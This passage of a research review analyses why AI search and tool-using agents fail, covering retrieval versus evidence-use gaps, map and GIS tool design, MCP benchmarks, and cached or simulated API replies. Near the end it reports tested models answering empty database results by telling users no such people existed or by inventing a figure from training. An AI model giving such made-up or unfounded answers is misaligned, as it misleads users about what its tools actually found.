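| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 |

The weakest agent searched the most and the strongest searched the least. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new evidence, counting any documents the agent opened before its next search. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as runs that ended in a right one. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra length mostly to agents continuing to search when they have not found the answer.

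The errors fall into two kinds. In a retrieval gap, the agent answered wrongly and had never retrieved a gold document. In a utilization gap, it answered wrongly although it had retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6–64.1% of the errors for five of the agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same accuracy, but most of DeepSeek's errors are retrieval gaps, while slightly more than half of Kimi's are utilization gaps.

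These records let us apply the formula to real agents. GLM 5.1 retrieved at least one gold document on 86.0% of questions and gpt-oss-120b on 59.6%. If neither could answer without one, their use rates were about 86% and 64%. With GLM's finding rate and its own use rate, gpt-oss-120b would have scored about 55%, closing less than half of the 36-point gap in accuracy between them. With its own finding rate and GLM's use rate, it would have scored about 51%.

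These use rates are rough, because an agent can retrieve a gold document and still lack sufficient evidence. Gold documents contain the final answer but may not contain the facts that show it is correct. A document also counts as retrieved if the agent saw only its first 512 tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that on 13.5% of questions no gold document has the answer that early. An agent that never opened the full page on such a question effectively still lacked the evidence. In 43.2% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b found a gold document but still failed, it had found only some of the gold documents.

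Runs that never produced an answer also make it harder to separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it ran out of context, and Liu and colleagues counted these as errors. Excluding them lowers the retrieval-gap share of its errors from 56.9% to 39.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its unfinished runs had found no gold document.

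The strongest evidence that retrieval matters comes from comparing agents on the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. On 366 questions, only some agents retrieved a gold document. Those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the rest 2.2%. Liu and colleagues take the 2.2% as a sign that agents almost never answer from memory alone. But memory can still help indirectly, because a model that half remembers the answer will search for it by name and find the gold document at once, which then counts as successful searching. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that this is common, since more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate skill at searching from knowledge of what to search for.

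*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that four models used retrieved evidence only 24.7–32.2% of the time. This figure and the use rate of 64–86% per question can both be correct, because the lower one counts each retrieval separately and checks whether the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds. By that count, an agent that retrieves the same page four times and uses it once has a use rate of 25%, even though it gets the question right. Only the rate per question fits the formula.

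Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the live web, using 200 BrowseComp questions and four of the agents. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68–88% of errors. Because the whole web is not labelled, a language model judged whether the collected facts were sufficient, so this result is less certain than the others.

### Similar accuracy from unequal evidence

Search services can also supply different amounts of evidence with little effect on the score. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave one GPT-5.4 agent the same 100 difficult questions with each of three commercial search APIs, keeping the prompt, the 10-turn limit and the tool for opening pages the same. The agent got 25 questions right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl.

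A second model, Kimi K2.6, then judged whether each page the agent had seen made the correct answer available. Brave's search results alone did so on 30 questions, and Tavily's and Firecrawl's on 16 each. The pages the agent opened added 3 questions for Brave, 8 for Tavily and 3 for Firecrawl. The finding rates were therefore 33%, 24% and 19%, and the accuracies were practically identical.

With Firecrawl, the agent answered 26 questions correctly but saw the evidence on 19 questions. If Kimi K2.6's labels are accurate, at least 7 correct answers had no single page that supported them, an unsupported rate of at least 9%. The labels may be too strict, because Kimi judged one page at a time. If the agent combined facts from two pages, neither page would count as sufficient. In a manual check of 180 labels, one of the researchers agreed with Kimi in 94.3% of the clear cases.

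The agent had more evidence with Brave than with Firecrawl but got no more answers right, so it must have used the evidence less well or compensated less for missing evidence in other ways. Brave's results were also much longer, with a median of 7,810 tokens per question compared with 2,704 for Firecrawl, and longer results contain more distractions. In one case, a Brave result listed the five seasons that Blake Shelton, a singer and television coach, had won between 2015 and 2023, but the agent answered nine, his total number of wins, which nearby results repeated.

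Counting how often the answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text would have overstated how often the agent found the evidence, because a short answer such as "5" can turn up on almost any page. Among the questions the agent got wrong, the answer appeared in the retrieved text for 57 with Brave, 56 with Tavily and 53 with Firecrawl, far more than the number with real evidence.

The three services also helped with different questions. All three led to a correct answer on only 10 of the 100 questions, and at least one did on 44. Choosing the best service for each question would have raised accuracy from 26% to 44%, but would have required knowing the answers in advance. With so few questions, the true accuracy could also differ by several points between services, so Selvam and Ghosh do not call them equivalent.

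### The loop and the missing map text

A low agent score on the map questions could come from the ReAct loop rather than from missing text. In runs by Hasan and colleagues, ReAct agents given the text scored slightly higher than plain models reading it. Without the text, the agents' scores fell by 15 and 17 points, which suggests that missing text was the cause.

Hasan and colleagues do not say whether the ReAct agents that had the text could also call the map tools. Three other agent designs in the same experiment could, and they averaged between 1.5 and 4 Google Maps calls per question even with the text. If the ReAct agents could too, their scores reflect the loop, the text and the tools together, and part of their small gain over the plain model may come from extra facts from the tools. The ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Turbo without the text is also identical to the score in MapEval. Hasan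 and colleagues probably took it from there, in which case the prompts or step limits may differ between the runs with and without text.

The ReAct loop did not help on every kind of question. With the text supplied, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on place information by 16 points but lowered its score on nearby places by 5. It also lowered Qwen's score on routes by 7 points.

How much accuracy an agent loses without the text depends on how easily it can recover the missing facts. Hasan and colleagues' MapAgent has a separate agent for map requests, and some of its tools combine several Google services in one call. Without the text, its accuracy fell 7 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5 with Qwen, less than half of ReAct's losses. Both designs faced the same questions with the same text missing, so the difference comes from how well each could recover the facts.

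### What supplied evidence leaves out

An oracle test removes the search and also tells the model which documents are relevant. In a BrowseComp question, the hard part is often working out which person or place the clues describe, and a set of pages about that person or place nearly gives it away. An agent that retrieves the same pages among fifty others still has to recognise them. Chen and colleagues also kept only the questions for which people had confirmed that the documents were enough, which accounts for some of GPT-4.1's 93.49% oracle score.

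Supplied evidence is also cleaner than what an agent normally works with. Kim and colleagues found that 74.4% of the text in an agent's context at the end of its BM25 searches came from outside the labelled documents. Such text can lower the use rate. If GPT-4.1's use rate were 64%, the same as gpt-oss-120b's, instead of 93%, its implied finding rate with BM25 would be 23% instead of 16%. Kim and colleagues also report two setups that exposed nearly the same share of the labelled evidence, 54.4% and 55.4%, but scored 48.2% and 62.7%. The higher-scoring setup kept less than half as much text in the context, but the two differ in other ways, so the shorter context is only one possible reason for the gap.

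BrowseComp-Plus documents average more than 5,000 words, and the documents for one question total over 30,000. They exceeded Qwen3-32B's context window on 50 of the 830 questions, and Chen and colleagues counted all 50 as errors. The model scored 83.25% on the full set and 88.6% on the other 780 questions. An agent that reads short extracts might avoid this problem.

The result also depends on which model reads the documents. Liu and colleagues gave the labelled documents to GPT-4o, which scored 87.5%, 6 points below GPT-4.1 on the same questions. They compared GPT-4o's score with the 59.5% average of their six agents. As they note, the 28-point gap reflects both better evidence and a change of model, so it does not measure how much perfect search would improve any one agent.

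A score with guaranteed evidence is not always an upper limit. Andreev (2026), in *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, tested a system that searches long archives of group conversations, with Grok 4.3 answering the questions. When the system could pass 16,000 tokens to the model, ordinary search led to 69.66% correct answers, and a version guaranteed to include every labelled message led to 67.42%. That is a difference of two answers out of 89 questions, which could easily be chance. Giving the model the whole archive, about 70,000 tokens, led to 74.16%, six more correct answers than the version with guaranteed evidence. This could also be chance, but there is reason to expect a gain, because the surrounding conversation can help a model interpret the labelled messages, and the person labelling them may have missed some that matter. An agent that matches its score with guaranteed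 evidence may therefore still have an imperfect search.

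## How the number and design of tools affect accuracy

Hard-to-use tools are one reason agents lack evidence. Dihan and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy drop in MapEval to "tool complexity", which covers several problems. An agent may have too many tools to choose from, or tools that look alike. The tools may have strict rules about their arguments, or a call may need a value that only an earlier call can supply. These problems need different fixes, and they do not all reduce accuracy by the same amount.

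### Four difficulties in five map tools

| Tool | Arguments | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| PlaceSearch | name, address | identifier of the first match |
| PlaceDetails | place identifier | address, opening hours, rating |
| TravelTime | two place identifiers, mode of travel | duration and distance |
| Directions | two place identifiers, mode of travel | available routes |
| NearbySearch | place identifier, type of business, ordering, radius | list of places |

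MapEval gives agents only five tools, so the number of tools can hardly explain why they failed. Similarity between tools is also a minor difficulty. TravelTime and Directions take the same arguments, but either could answer a question about how long a drive takes, because Google's routes include a time and a distance. Only a question about the roads themselves needs Directions.

NearbySearch has the strictest rules. To count the shopping malls within 500 metres of Berlin Cathedral, the agent has to order the results by prominence and set the radius to 500. To find the cafe nearest to a museum, it has to order them by distance and omit the radius. The machine-readable default is distance, so an agent that sets a radius without changing the ordering makes a forbidden call. Checking the call against the schema would not catch this error, because the schema declares the ordering as text and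 the radius as an optional whole number, and the rule that connects them appears only in a written description. The type of business is also free text. The description gives restaurants and hospitals as examples, so the model has to guess the label for a cash machine.

Four of the five tools accept only place identifiers, which a model cannot work out without an earlier call. Almost every question therefore begins with a call to PlaceSearch. If that call returns the wrong place, every later call can succeed and still return useless information about the wrong place.

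In the failed runs, Dihan and colleagues found calls that left out a required argument or used incompatible values. These errors hurt accuracy most on questions about nearby places. They did not count the argument errors by type, so it is unclear how many wrong answers came from the radius rule and how many from, say, a badly chosen type of business.

### What fifteen calls do to accuracy

The Tokyo question about how many sights a visitor can reach on foot needs identifiers for five places. If a walk takes the same time in both directions, there are also 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 walking times between pairs of places, which makes 15 calls. Suppose that each call succeeds 98% of the time, that failures are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. The chance that all 15 calls succeed is

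$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$$

About one run in four would contain a failed call, even though each call looks reliable. Real failures tend to cluster because a model that misreads a schema once will probably misread it again, so more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts.

The 98% is reasonable for a good model. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often tool calls by 20 models returned a result without an error. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server, and it usually offers several related tools. GPT-5's calls succeeded 99.1% of the time and GPT-4o's 92.8%. The lowest rate was 86.2%, for a small model from Mistral.

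Agents can recover from failed calls, though. Let $p$ be the chance that a call succeeds at the first attempt, $d$ the chance that the agent notices a failure, and $s$ the chance that a second attempt works. With one retry, the chance that a step ends well is

$$q = p + (1 - p)\,d\,s$$

The table below gives $q^{15}$, the share of 15-call runs in which every step ultimately succeeds, assuming a second attempt is as likely to work as the first ($s = p$).

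| Success per call (%) | No recovery (%) | Agent notices half its failures (%) | Agent notices all its failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 33.7 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
| 98 | 73.9 | 85.7 | 99.4 |
| 99 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 99.9 |

An agent whose calls fail 7% of the time but that notices every failure finishes more clean runs than one whose calls fail 1% of the time and that notices none. The chance of noticing a failure, $d$, depends largely on the tool. It is close to 1 when the tool rejects a radius with an error message. It is close to 0 when a search returns a normal-looking identifier for the wrong hotel, or when a service sends bad data without warning. The chance of recovering from a noticed failure, $s$, depends on the model. It drops to zero when an agent responds to an error by sending the same request again, as MapEval's agents did with routes that don't exist.

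Newer agents recover from most of the errors they can see. In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 349 tasks in a geographic information system (GIS), software that planners and surveyors use to analyse maps. The agents ran in a ReAct loop with 128 functions and a limit of 50 calls. Qwen3.6-27B, a small downloadable model, made 22.4 calls per task and got an error on 12.0% of them. Under the formula that assumes no recovery, only about 6% of its runs would have been free of errors, yet it solved 17.8% of the tasks. Clustered errors and short tasks could explain some of the difference, but the failed runs also suggest that agents usually recover. Of the six models' 1,381 wrong runs, Pothuri and colleagues found that only 47 (3.4%) had a tool failure that the agent never got past.

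### Longer lists and similar tools

Real agents often have far more than five tools. There is only limited evidence that accuracy falls as the number of tools grows, though it ought to, because each added tool lengthens the prompt and gives the model another chance to choose badly.

The 104 tasks in MCP-Bench need tools from one, two or three servers. Wang and colleagues added ten irrelevant servers to each task, which gave the model more than 100 extra tools, and worded the tasks so that no tool name appeared. Every model still named a tool that existed in at least 96% of its calls. But every task included the extra servers, so there is no score without them for comparison. The closest available comparison is between single-server and multi-server tasks, scored from 0 to 1 with heavy reliance on another model's ratings. GPT-5 scored 0.749 on single-server tasks and 0.750 on multi-server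 tasks, while GPT-4o fell from 0.607 to 0.581 and Qwen3-235B from 0.702 to 0.649. Wang and colleagues describe Qwen3-235B as stable at above 0.70, but its multi-server score is below that. Multi-server tasks also require more coordination, so even these small drops may have little to do with the number of tools.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPAgentBench*, came closer to a clean experiment. For each of 178 tasks, they put the correct tools in a list with distractors, some unrelated and some easy to confuse with the right ones. They then ran three models on lists of different lengths. They report a slight downward trend as the list grew, except that DeepSeek-V3.2 improved a little between 10 and 20 tools. They plot this result but give no numbers for it, and describe the trend only as "slight".

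Once a library has hundreds of tools, developers may let the agent search for them instead of listing them all in the prompt. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools. The agent describes the tool it wants, and the search returns the five closest matches. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks, and most of the other 11 models completed between 30% and 50%.

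Mo and colleagues had people read the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and nearly half of the failures came from the search for tools. On a task to convert a YouTube video to MP3, for example, the search could miss the right tool because its description referred to extracting audio tracks. In other runs the agent asked for the wrong thing, such as a single tool that would both summarise the news and save it as a PDF, when the library had a separate tool for each job. Agents fail in the same two ways when they search for documents, and a better search engine would fix only the missed matches.

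Mo and colleagues also changed how many tools the search returned to Claude Sonnet 4:

| Tools returned per search | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.21 |
| 5 | 78.95 |
| 10 | 78.95 |

The agent completed 14 fewer tasks when only one tool was returned, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Doubling the list from five to ten did not change the total. A language model marked the tasks and agreed with human markers only about four times in five, so small differences would mean little. Still, the result doesn't suggest that a few extra tools confuse a strong model.

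*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen et al., 2025) offers indirect support. Its ReAct agents had between 76 and 125 tools on every task, easy or hard. GPT-5 did best, completing fewer than 60% of the 101 tasks and only 39.02% of the 41 hardest. Since the tool lists were about equally long throughout, their length cannot explain why the hard tasks were harder.

Similar tools seem to reduce accuracy more than long tool lists do. Pothuri and colleagues found that in 13.4% of wrong runs, the agent had picked a function that sounded right but computed something else. The agent typically used a plain spatial join, which attaches the data in one map layer to the features of another by position, when the task needed a join that also adds up the results. Both functions accept the same kinds of input and return a valid file, so the agent gets no error message. Clearer names and descriptions would probably help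 more here than removing unrelated functions.

### An extra tool can raise accuracy

MapEval includes an experiment in which adding a tool made models much better. Dihan and colleagues picked out 47 questions about straight-line distances and 24 about compass directions, printed the facts in the prompt, and gave the models a calculator for each kind. The distance calculator applies the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance $D$ over the surface of a sphere:

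$$D = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the latitudes of the two places, and $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Language models are bad at this kind of arithmetic. Without the calculator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the distance from the Eiffel Tower to Mont Saint-Michel at 284 km, while the formula gives 280 km. Its answer was marked right because the other options were 230, 250 and 310 km.

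| Model | Distances right of 47, no calculator | Distances right of 47, calculator | Directions right of 24, no calculator | Directions right of 24, calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 40 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 33 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 37 | 7 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9 | 26 | 5 | 15 |
| Average of all 11 models | 18.6 | 32.5 | 12.8 | 20.6 |

With a calculator, Claude's accuracy on distances rose from 51.06% to 85.11%. All 11 models improved on both kinds of question, including GPT-4o-mini, which did worst as a map agent. So whether a tool helps depends on what work it replaces and what inputs it needs. The calculator took over calculations that the models did badly, and its inputs were coordinates already in the prompt. The map tools take over collecting facts, which a person had done well in the other condition, and they need identifiers that the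 agent has to fetch first.

The models had no map tools in this experiment, so it does not show how much an agent with six tools would gain. Dihan and colleagues also tested only two kinds of question, which they chose because models struggled with them, and a calculator would not help with a question about opening hours.

### Valid calls with the wrong arguments

Most models now rarely break a schema. In MCP-Bench, calls matched the required format at least 98% of the time for 12 of the 20 models, and 85.0% of the time for the worst, Llama 3.2 90B. But a call can match the format and still have wrong or incomplete arguments. MCP-Bench also used a model to rate the arguments for correctness and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.749 and GPT-4o 0.587, although 99.3% and 98.3% of their calls had the right format. The two measures have different scales, so the gap between them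 isn't a count of errors, but it suggests that the format check misses most of what can go wrong.

*GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 117 GIS tools for 53 tasks that took 6.7 calls on average. A step counted as correct if the agent's last call for that step used the same tool as the reference solution with equivalent arguments, so a mistake that the agent later repaired did not count against it. The best ReAct agent still got 54.15% of the steps right.

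Part of that shortfall comes from choosing the wrong tool. The same agent chose the right tools in the right order for 69.73% of the steps, so roughly 78% of those steps also had correct arguments. This estimate is loose because Yu and colleagues aligned the steps differently for the two measures, but about one step in six had a suitable tool with incorrect arguments, such as the wrong distance or coordinate system.

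Yu and colleagues also ran the models in a simpler agent without ReAct's written reasoning. Moving to ReAct raised the share of correct steps from 39.84% to 54.15% for the best model and from 40.41% to 46.74% for DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it from 35.39% to 32.70% for GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to feedback from the tools, but they describe the simpler agent as receiving that feedback too, so the written reasoning may explain the gains instead. They also call the best model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the text and Claude 3.5 in the tables. These models were released well over a year apart, so the result is weak evidence about how well models choose arguments in 2026.

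### Calls that depend on earlier calls

*MCPAgentBench* separates tasks by how their tool calls depend on one another. Liu and colleagues replaced the real services with local imitations, so failures in outside services can't explain a low score. A task counts as finished only if the agent makes exactly the expected calls, with the expected arguments where these are fixed. The figures below are averages over 11 models from 2025.

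| Calls the task needs | Everyday tasks (%) | Professional tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90.5 | 85.2 |
| Two, independent of each other | 74.8 | 62.4 |
| Two, one after the other | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Several, in a mix of both patterns | 48.6 | 34.8 |

If a second call only added a second separate chance to fail, accuracy would be the square of the first row, or 82% and 73%. The models scored lower than that on independent calls and lower still on sequential ones. On professional tasks, accuracy was 14 points lower on sequential calls than on independent ones, though both groups required two calls. Each two-call group has only 20 tasks and the groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to chance. On everyday tasks, some models did better on sequential calls. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 92.5% on sequential calls and 77.5% on independent ones.

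One hard task in *LiveMCP-101* shows how long these chains can become. A father wants to take his son to a home game of the boy's favourite basketball team, and the only clue to the team is that its name was inspired by a Spielberg science-fiction film. The agent has to identify the team, find its arena, calculate the date 60 days ahead, search for a room for the night before, and keep only rooms within 12 minutes' walk of the arena that cost between $150 and $160. If it picks the wrong team, the report will be about the wrong city even if every later call succeeds.

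Pothuri and colleagues looked for the point where such chains break. They took tasks from questions that working analysts posted on a GIS forum, and changed the places and data so that models could not have memorised the answers. The reference solutions take 11.7 calls on average and 43 at most. To pass, an agent must produce a file that matches the reference within a small tolerance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 32.7%. The table shows the most relevant labels that Pothuri and colleagues gave to the failed runs. A run could have more than one label.

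| What went wrong | Share of wrong runs (%) |
|---|---|
| A necessary operation was missing | 28.3 |
| Operations came in the wrong order | 18.4 |
| The agent repeated or undid its own work | 14.4 |
| All operations present and in order, cause unknown | 14.1 |
| The agent used a similar but wrong function | 13.4 |
| The agent never wrote the output file | 9.9 |
| An argument or formula was wrong | 7.8 |
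| The agent never got past a tool failure | 3.4 |

In a typical ordering error, the agent computed slope from a gridded elevation map and then resized the grid cells, which gives different slopes from resizing first. No function returns an error in this case. Pothuri and colleagues conclude that planning failures matter much more than malformed calls.

That conclusion is mostly right but somewhat overstated. Missing and misordered operations are the two most common labels, but together they account for at most 47% of the wrong runs. The diagnoses also rely heavily on the sequence of function names, which doesn't reveal a bad argument, so the 14.1% of runs with an unknown cause may include many argument errors. If all of those runs had a wrong argument, the share of runs with one would rise from 7.8% to about 22%.

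DORA, one of the twelve tests that Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed, asks agents to assess disasters from satellite images and other map data. When three of its agents were given the correct order of tools, they matched the reference sequence 26 to 29 points more often, but their accuracy rose by only 1.1 to 4.4 points. This small gain suggests that choosing and ordering tools is not the whole problem. Having the correct order does not prevent an agent from connecting a tool to the wrong earlier result, which happened in 38.5% of DORA's errors. For example, an agent might measure an area on the wrong mask (an image layer that marks certain pixels).

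DORA's result deserves more weight on this point because it comes from changing one thing and measuring the effect, while the *GISAgentBench* labels only describe runs that had already failed. An omitted operation may be just one of several faults in a run, and supplying it might not have corrected the answer. Both tests still indicate that most of the problems arise between calls, where the agent has to know which results it needs, in what order, and which of them to pass on. DORA also shows that the problem grows with the number of calls. Angelidis and colleagues compared the best of five agents with an expert's sequence of calls. The agent was 7 points behind on tasks that took two or three calls and 56 points behind on those that took 11 or more. The expert's sequence used the same image tools, so faults in the tools can't account for the widening gap.

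Dependence between calls is therefore the kind of complexity that reduces accuracy most in 2026, followed by tools that resemble one another and arguments that are valid but wrong. Long tool lists matter mainly when the agent has to search them, and agents can usually repair errors that a service reports. The exact size of the remaining loss is harder to state because *GISAgentBench* marks a nearly correct file as wrong. Gemini's files scored 0.663 on a second measure that gives partial credit. Pothuri and colleagues also deliberately left out Claude Fable 5, which they had used to write the reference solutions, so their best score is not the best that a model could have reached in 2026.

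For map agents, a tool that resolves a place name and fetches its details in one call should help more than a tidier tool list, as the combined tools in MapAgent suggest. Such a tool would not have corrected the answer in the printed Tokyo run, because every call shown returned a usable value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet considered the sights in the order the question listed them, stopped when Shibuya Crossing proved too far, and answered that the visitor could see only one place. The visitor also had time for the Tokyo Skytree, since 64 minutes for the temple, a walk of about 30 minutes and 90 minutes for the tower add up to about 184 of the 210 minutes available.

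## Changing, failing and frozen services

An agent's score can change because the service it queries has changed. MapEval's stored answer to the Giza question is "no" because the site closed at 4:30 PM when the annotators collected the data. If the site later stayed open until 6:00 PM, an agent using live Google Maps would find the new hours, correctly answer "yes" and be marked wrong. If ten of the 300 answers went out of date like this, an agent that would otherwise get 64% of those ten right would lose about six questions, or 2 percentage points. That is almost as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost by having to fetch the facts itself.

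### What changes in a live service

Some of the data changes constantly. Travel times depend on traffic and timetables, so the fastest route on a Monday morning may not be the fastest on a Sunday night. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent the same query to a commercial data service twice, two calls apart, and got 3,216,043 results, then 3,216,042.

Companies also retire services. MapEval's tools call Google's Places, Directions and Distance Matrix APIs, and Google moved all three to "Legacy" status on 1 March 2025. According to Google's *Legacy products and features*, existing projects can keep using them, but requests from a new project return an error by default. Someone setting up MapEval with a new project in 2026 would have to fill in a form to enable the old APIs, or rewrite the tools for their replacements, which take different requests. Google has set no shutdown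 date and promises at least 12 months' notice.

Services also throttle, refusing requests from a caller who sends too many. They usually return the status code 429, but one vendor that Li and colleagues tested returned 400, the code for a malformed request, which could lead an agent to rewrite a correct call. Li and colleagues waited four seconds between requests and repeated every rejected one to distinguish throttling from invalid requests, which fail every time. A tester who runs fifty agents at once without such checks may measure the vendor's request limit along with the model.

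ToolBench, a 2023 test built on 16,464 APIs from the RapidAPI marketplace, shows how quickly changing or failing services can make a benchmark unreliable. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) checked its APIs for *StableToolBench* and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. All four of the original agents they reran scored lower than ToolBench had reported. The grader, a GPT-3.5 model whose verdicts varied between runs, may have caused some of the drop. To isolate the effect of the services, Guo and colleagues switched off 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools at random, and scores fell substantially.

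### Storing the replies

The simplest remedy is a cache, a store of past replies that the scaffold returns when an agent repeats a request. Dihan and colleagues built one for MapEval and call it a pseudo-Google Maps. It holds 13,354 place records, 1,142 travel times, 317 sets of directions and 481 nearby searches. It indexes everything by Google's place identifiers, because people write a museum's name in many ways but its identifier stays the same. When an agent asks for a travel time, the tool returns the stored reply for those two identifiers and that mode of travel, or calls the real API if there isn't one.

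That fallback makes the service only partly frozen. PlaceSearch, the first step on almost every question, has no stored replies, so it queries Google every time. If Google's top result changes, the agent gets a different identifier, which may have no stored details, so those come from the live service too. One trip question could then combine a walking time from 2024 with opening hours from 2026.

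The fallback also means that two models may not be tested on the same data. A model gets the stored list if it searches for the type of business the annotator chose, with the same radius, but gets the current list if it words the search differently. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that API changes may make the dataset more suitable for archival use than for real-time applications.

A tester can go further and record everything. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a replay system for checking agents after a change to their code. In full replay, every tool and model call returns its recorded reply, and the result was identical in 20 repetitions. Full replay can't measure a new model, since the model's replies come from the recording. The system therefore lets the tester leave any part live, for example the tool while the model's replies stay fixed. Testing a new model with recorded tools would run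 into MapEval's problem, because the new model may make a call that nobody recorded.

### Inventing the missing replies

Guo and colleagues filled that gap with another language model. Their server handles each call in this order:

1. It looks for a stored reply to the same API with the same arguments.
2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo reads the API's documentation and up to five real examples, and writes a plausible reply.
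4. The server stores the new reply, whether real or invented, for next time.

With this server, switching off half of the tools no longer changed scores noticeably. The last step makes scores repeatable, but if the simulator generates a wrong reply once, every later agent that makes the same call receives it.

The cache also works best for agents like the ones that filled it. Its final version answered about 97% of calls from the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models whose earlier runs had supplied many of its records. For newer versions of the same models, it answered 75.8% to 91.4%. It answered least often when the agent explored several alternative paths, which produces more unusual calls. A model from 2026 would probably depend on the simulator more than either generation.

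Guo and colleagues tested the simulator by showing three people pairs of real and simulated replies from 70 APIs. They could not reliably tell which was real, and picked the simulated reply as the more realistic somewhat more often. In a separate check of 50 simulated replies, one person judged 90% to be reasonable given the documentation. Neither test checked whether the replies were true, and Guo and colleagues did not require them to be. They give the example of a weather service, where the simulator need only produce a sensible temperature. That is enough to test whether an agent can call the service and read the reply, but it would not work for MapEval, where the right answer depends on real facts such as when a particular museum closes.

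Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) objected in *SEAL* that running a simulator on demand adds its own randomness, so they replaced every real reply with a stored, simulated one. They accept that some of these replies may be fabricated, but argue that a benchmark needs fixed replies more than true ones. This is defensible if the score covers only the choice of tools and arguments. If the score also covers the final answer, it partly measures agreement with another model's simulated replies, which may be wrong.

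### Failures that look like data

A simulator also omits a kind of failure that is common in real services. Li and colleagues searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, varying only how they wrote the two filters.

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
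| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned status 200, the code for success, with no error message. The service uses the label "vp", so "vice_president" matched nobody, and a careful agent might recheck that result. The service also writes ranges with a comma, so it discarded "51-200" and returned 160,884 vice presidents at companies of every size, a result the agent would have little reason to recheck.

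To find out when this happens, Li and colleagues compared three calls for each parameter. The base call left the parameter out, the second gave it a valid value, and the third gave it an altered value that a language model might write, such as a synonym or a different number format. They compared the number of results and the first five rows. If the altered value returned the same results as the valid one, the service had processed it correctly. If it returned the same results as the base call, the service had dropped the filter. They also repeated the base call to see how much the results changed on their own, and left out five services whose results were unstable.

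They scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. When only the written description stated the rule, as in the table above, 44 of 61 misunderstood calls failed silently. When the schema stated the rule in a form that software could check, none of the 111 misunderstood calls failed silently.

The second figure depends on Monid, the company through which Li and colleagues reached all the vendors. Monid resells access to many APIs and checks each request against its schema. Its checker rejected 110 of those 111 calls before they reached a vendor. The result therefore shows that a checker catches calls that break the schema's declared rules, but reveals little about how the vendors would have treated them. Li and colleagues disclose that they work for or with Monid, and they tested only read-only services costing at most two cents a call. Their survey of public documentation does not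 depend on Monid. Of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published API descriptions, only 15.2% had any rule that software could check.

Twelve models then used three of the badly documented parameters on ordinary tasks. One was a person's department, and its description gave only one example, "executive", of at least 17 accepted terms. The models' calls failed silently on all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues put the accepted terms in the schema, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts. For the two parameters whose descriptions already listed all the terms, the models failed on 9 of 178 attempts.

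The agents' responses to empty results are more worrying. Li and colleagues let the models read the replies and try again for up to four turns, and 94 runs ended with an empty result. The model tried a different value in only 11 of those runs, and none of the 11 recovered. One model tried "information security", "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the database files such people under a broader term. In 41% of the 94 runs the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number that came from its training.

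In the retry formula from the discussion of tool design, the chance of noticing a failure is therefore about 12% and the chance that a second attempt works is zero, so retrying added nothing. These rates apply only after an agent has hit a bad parameter, and Li and colleagues chose the parameters because they were traps. With two other vendors, no call returned an empty result because of a wrong label. One needed language codes, which every model knew. The other described a car's condition as "used or new", and when asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" all 23 times. They got 21 plausible cars, but none had been selected for being certified.

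MapEval's NearbySearch can fail in the same way, because its agents have to guess the label for a type of business. This may explain part of the steep fall in accuracy on questions about nearby places.

Li and colleagues point out that a simulator can't reproduce failures such as a service ignoring a badly written filter, because the simulator generates its replies from documentation, and no documentation warns of such behavior. A store of real replies can reproduce these failures, but only for mistakes that earlier agents made.

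### Bad data or a bad request

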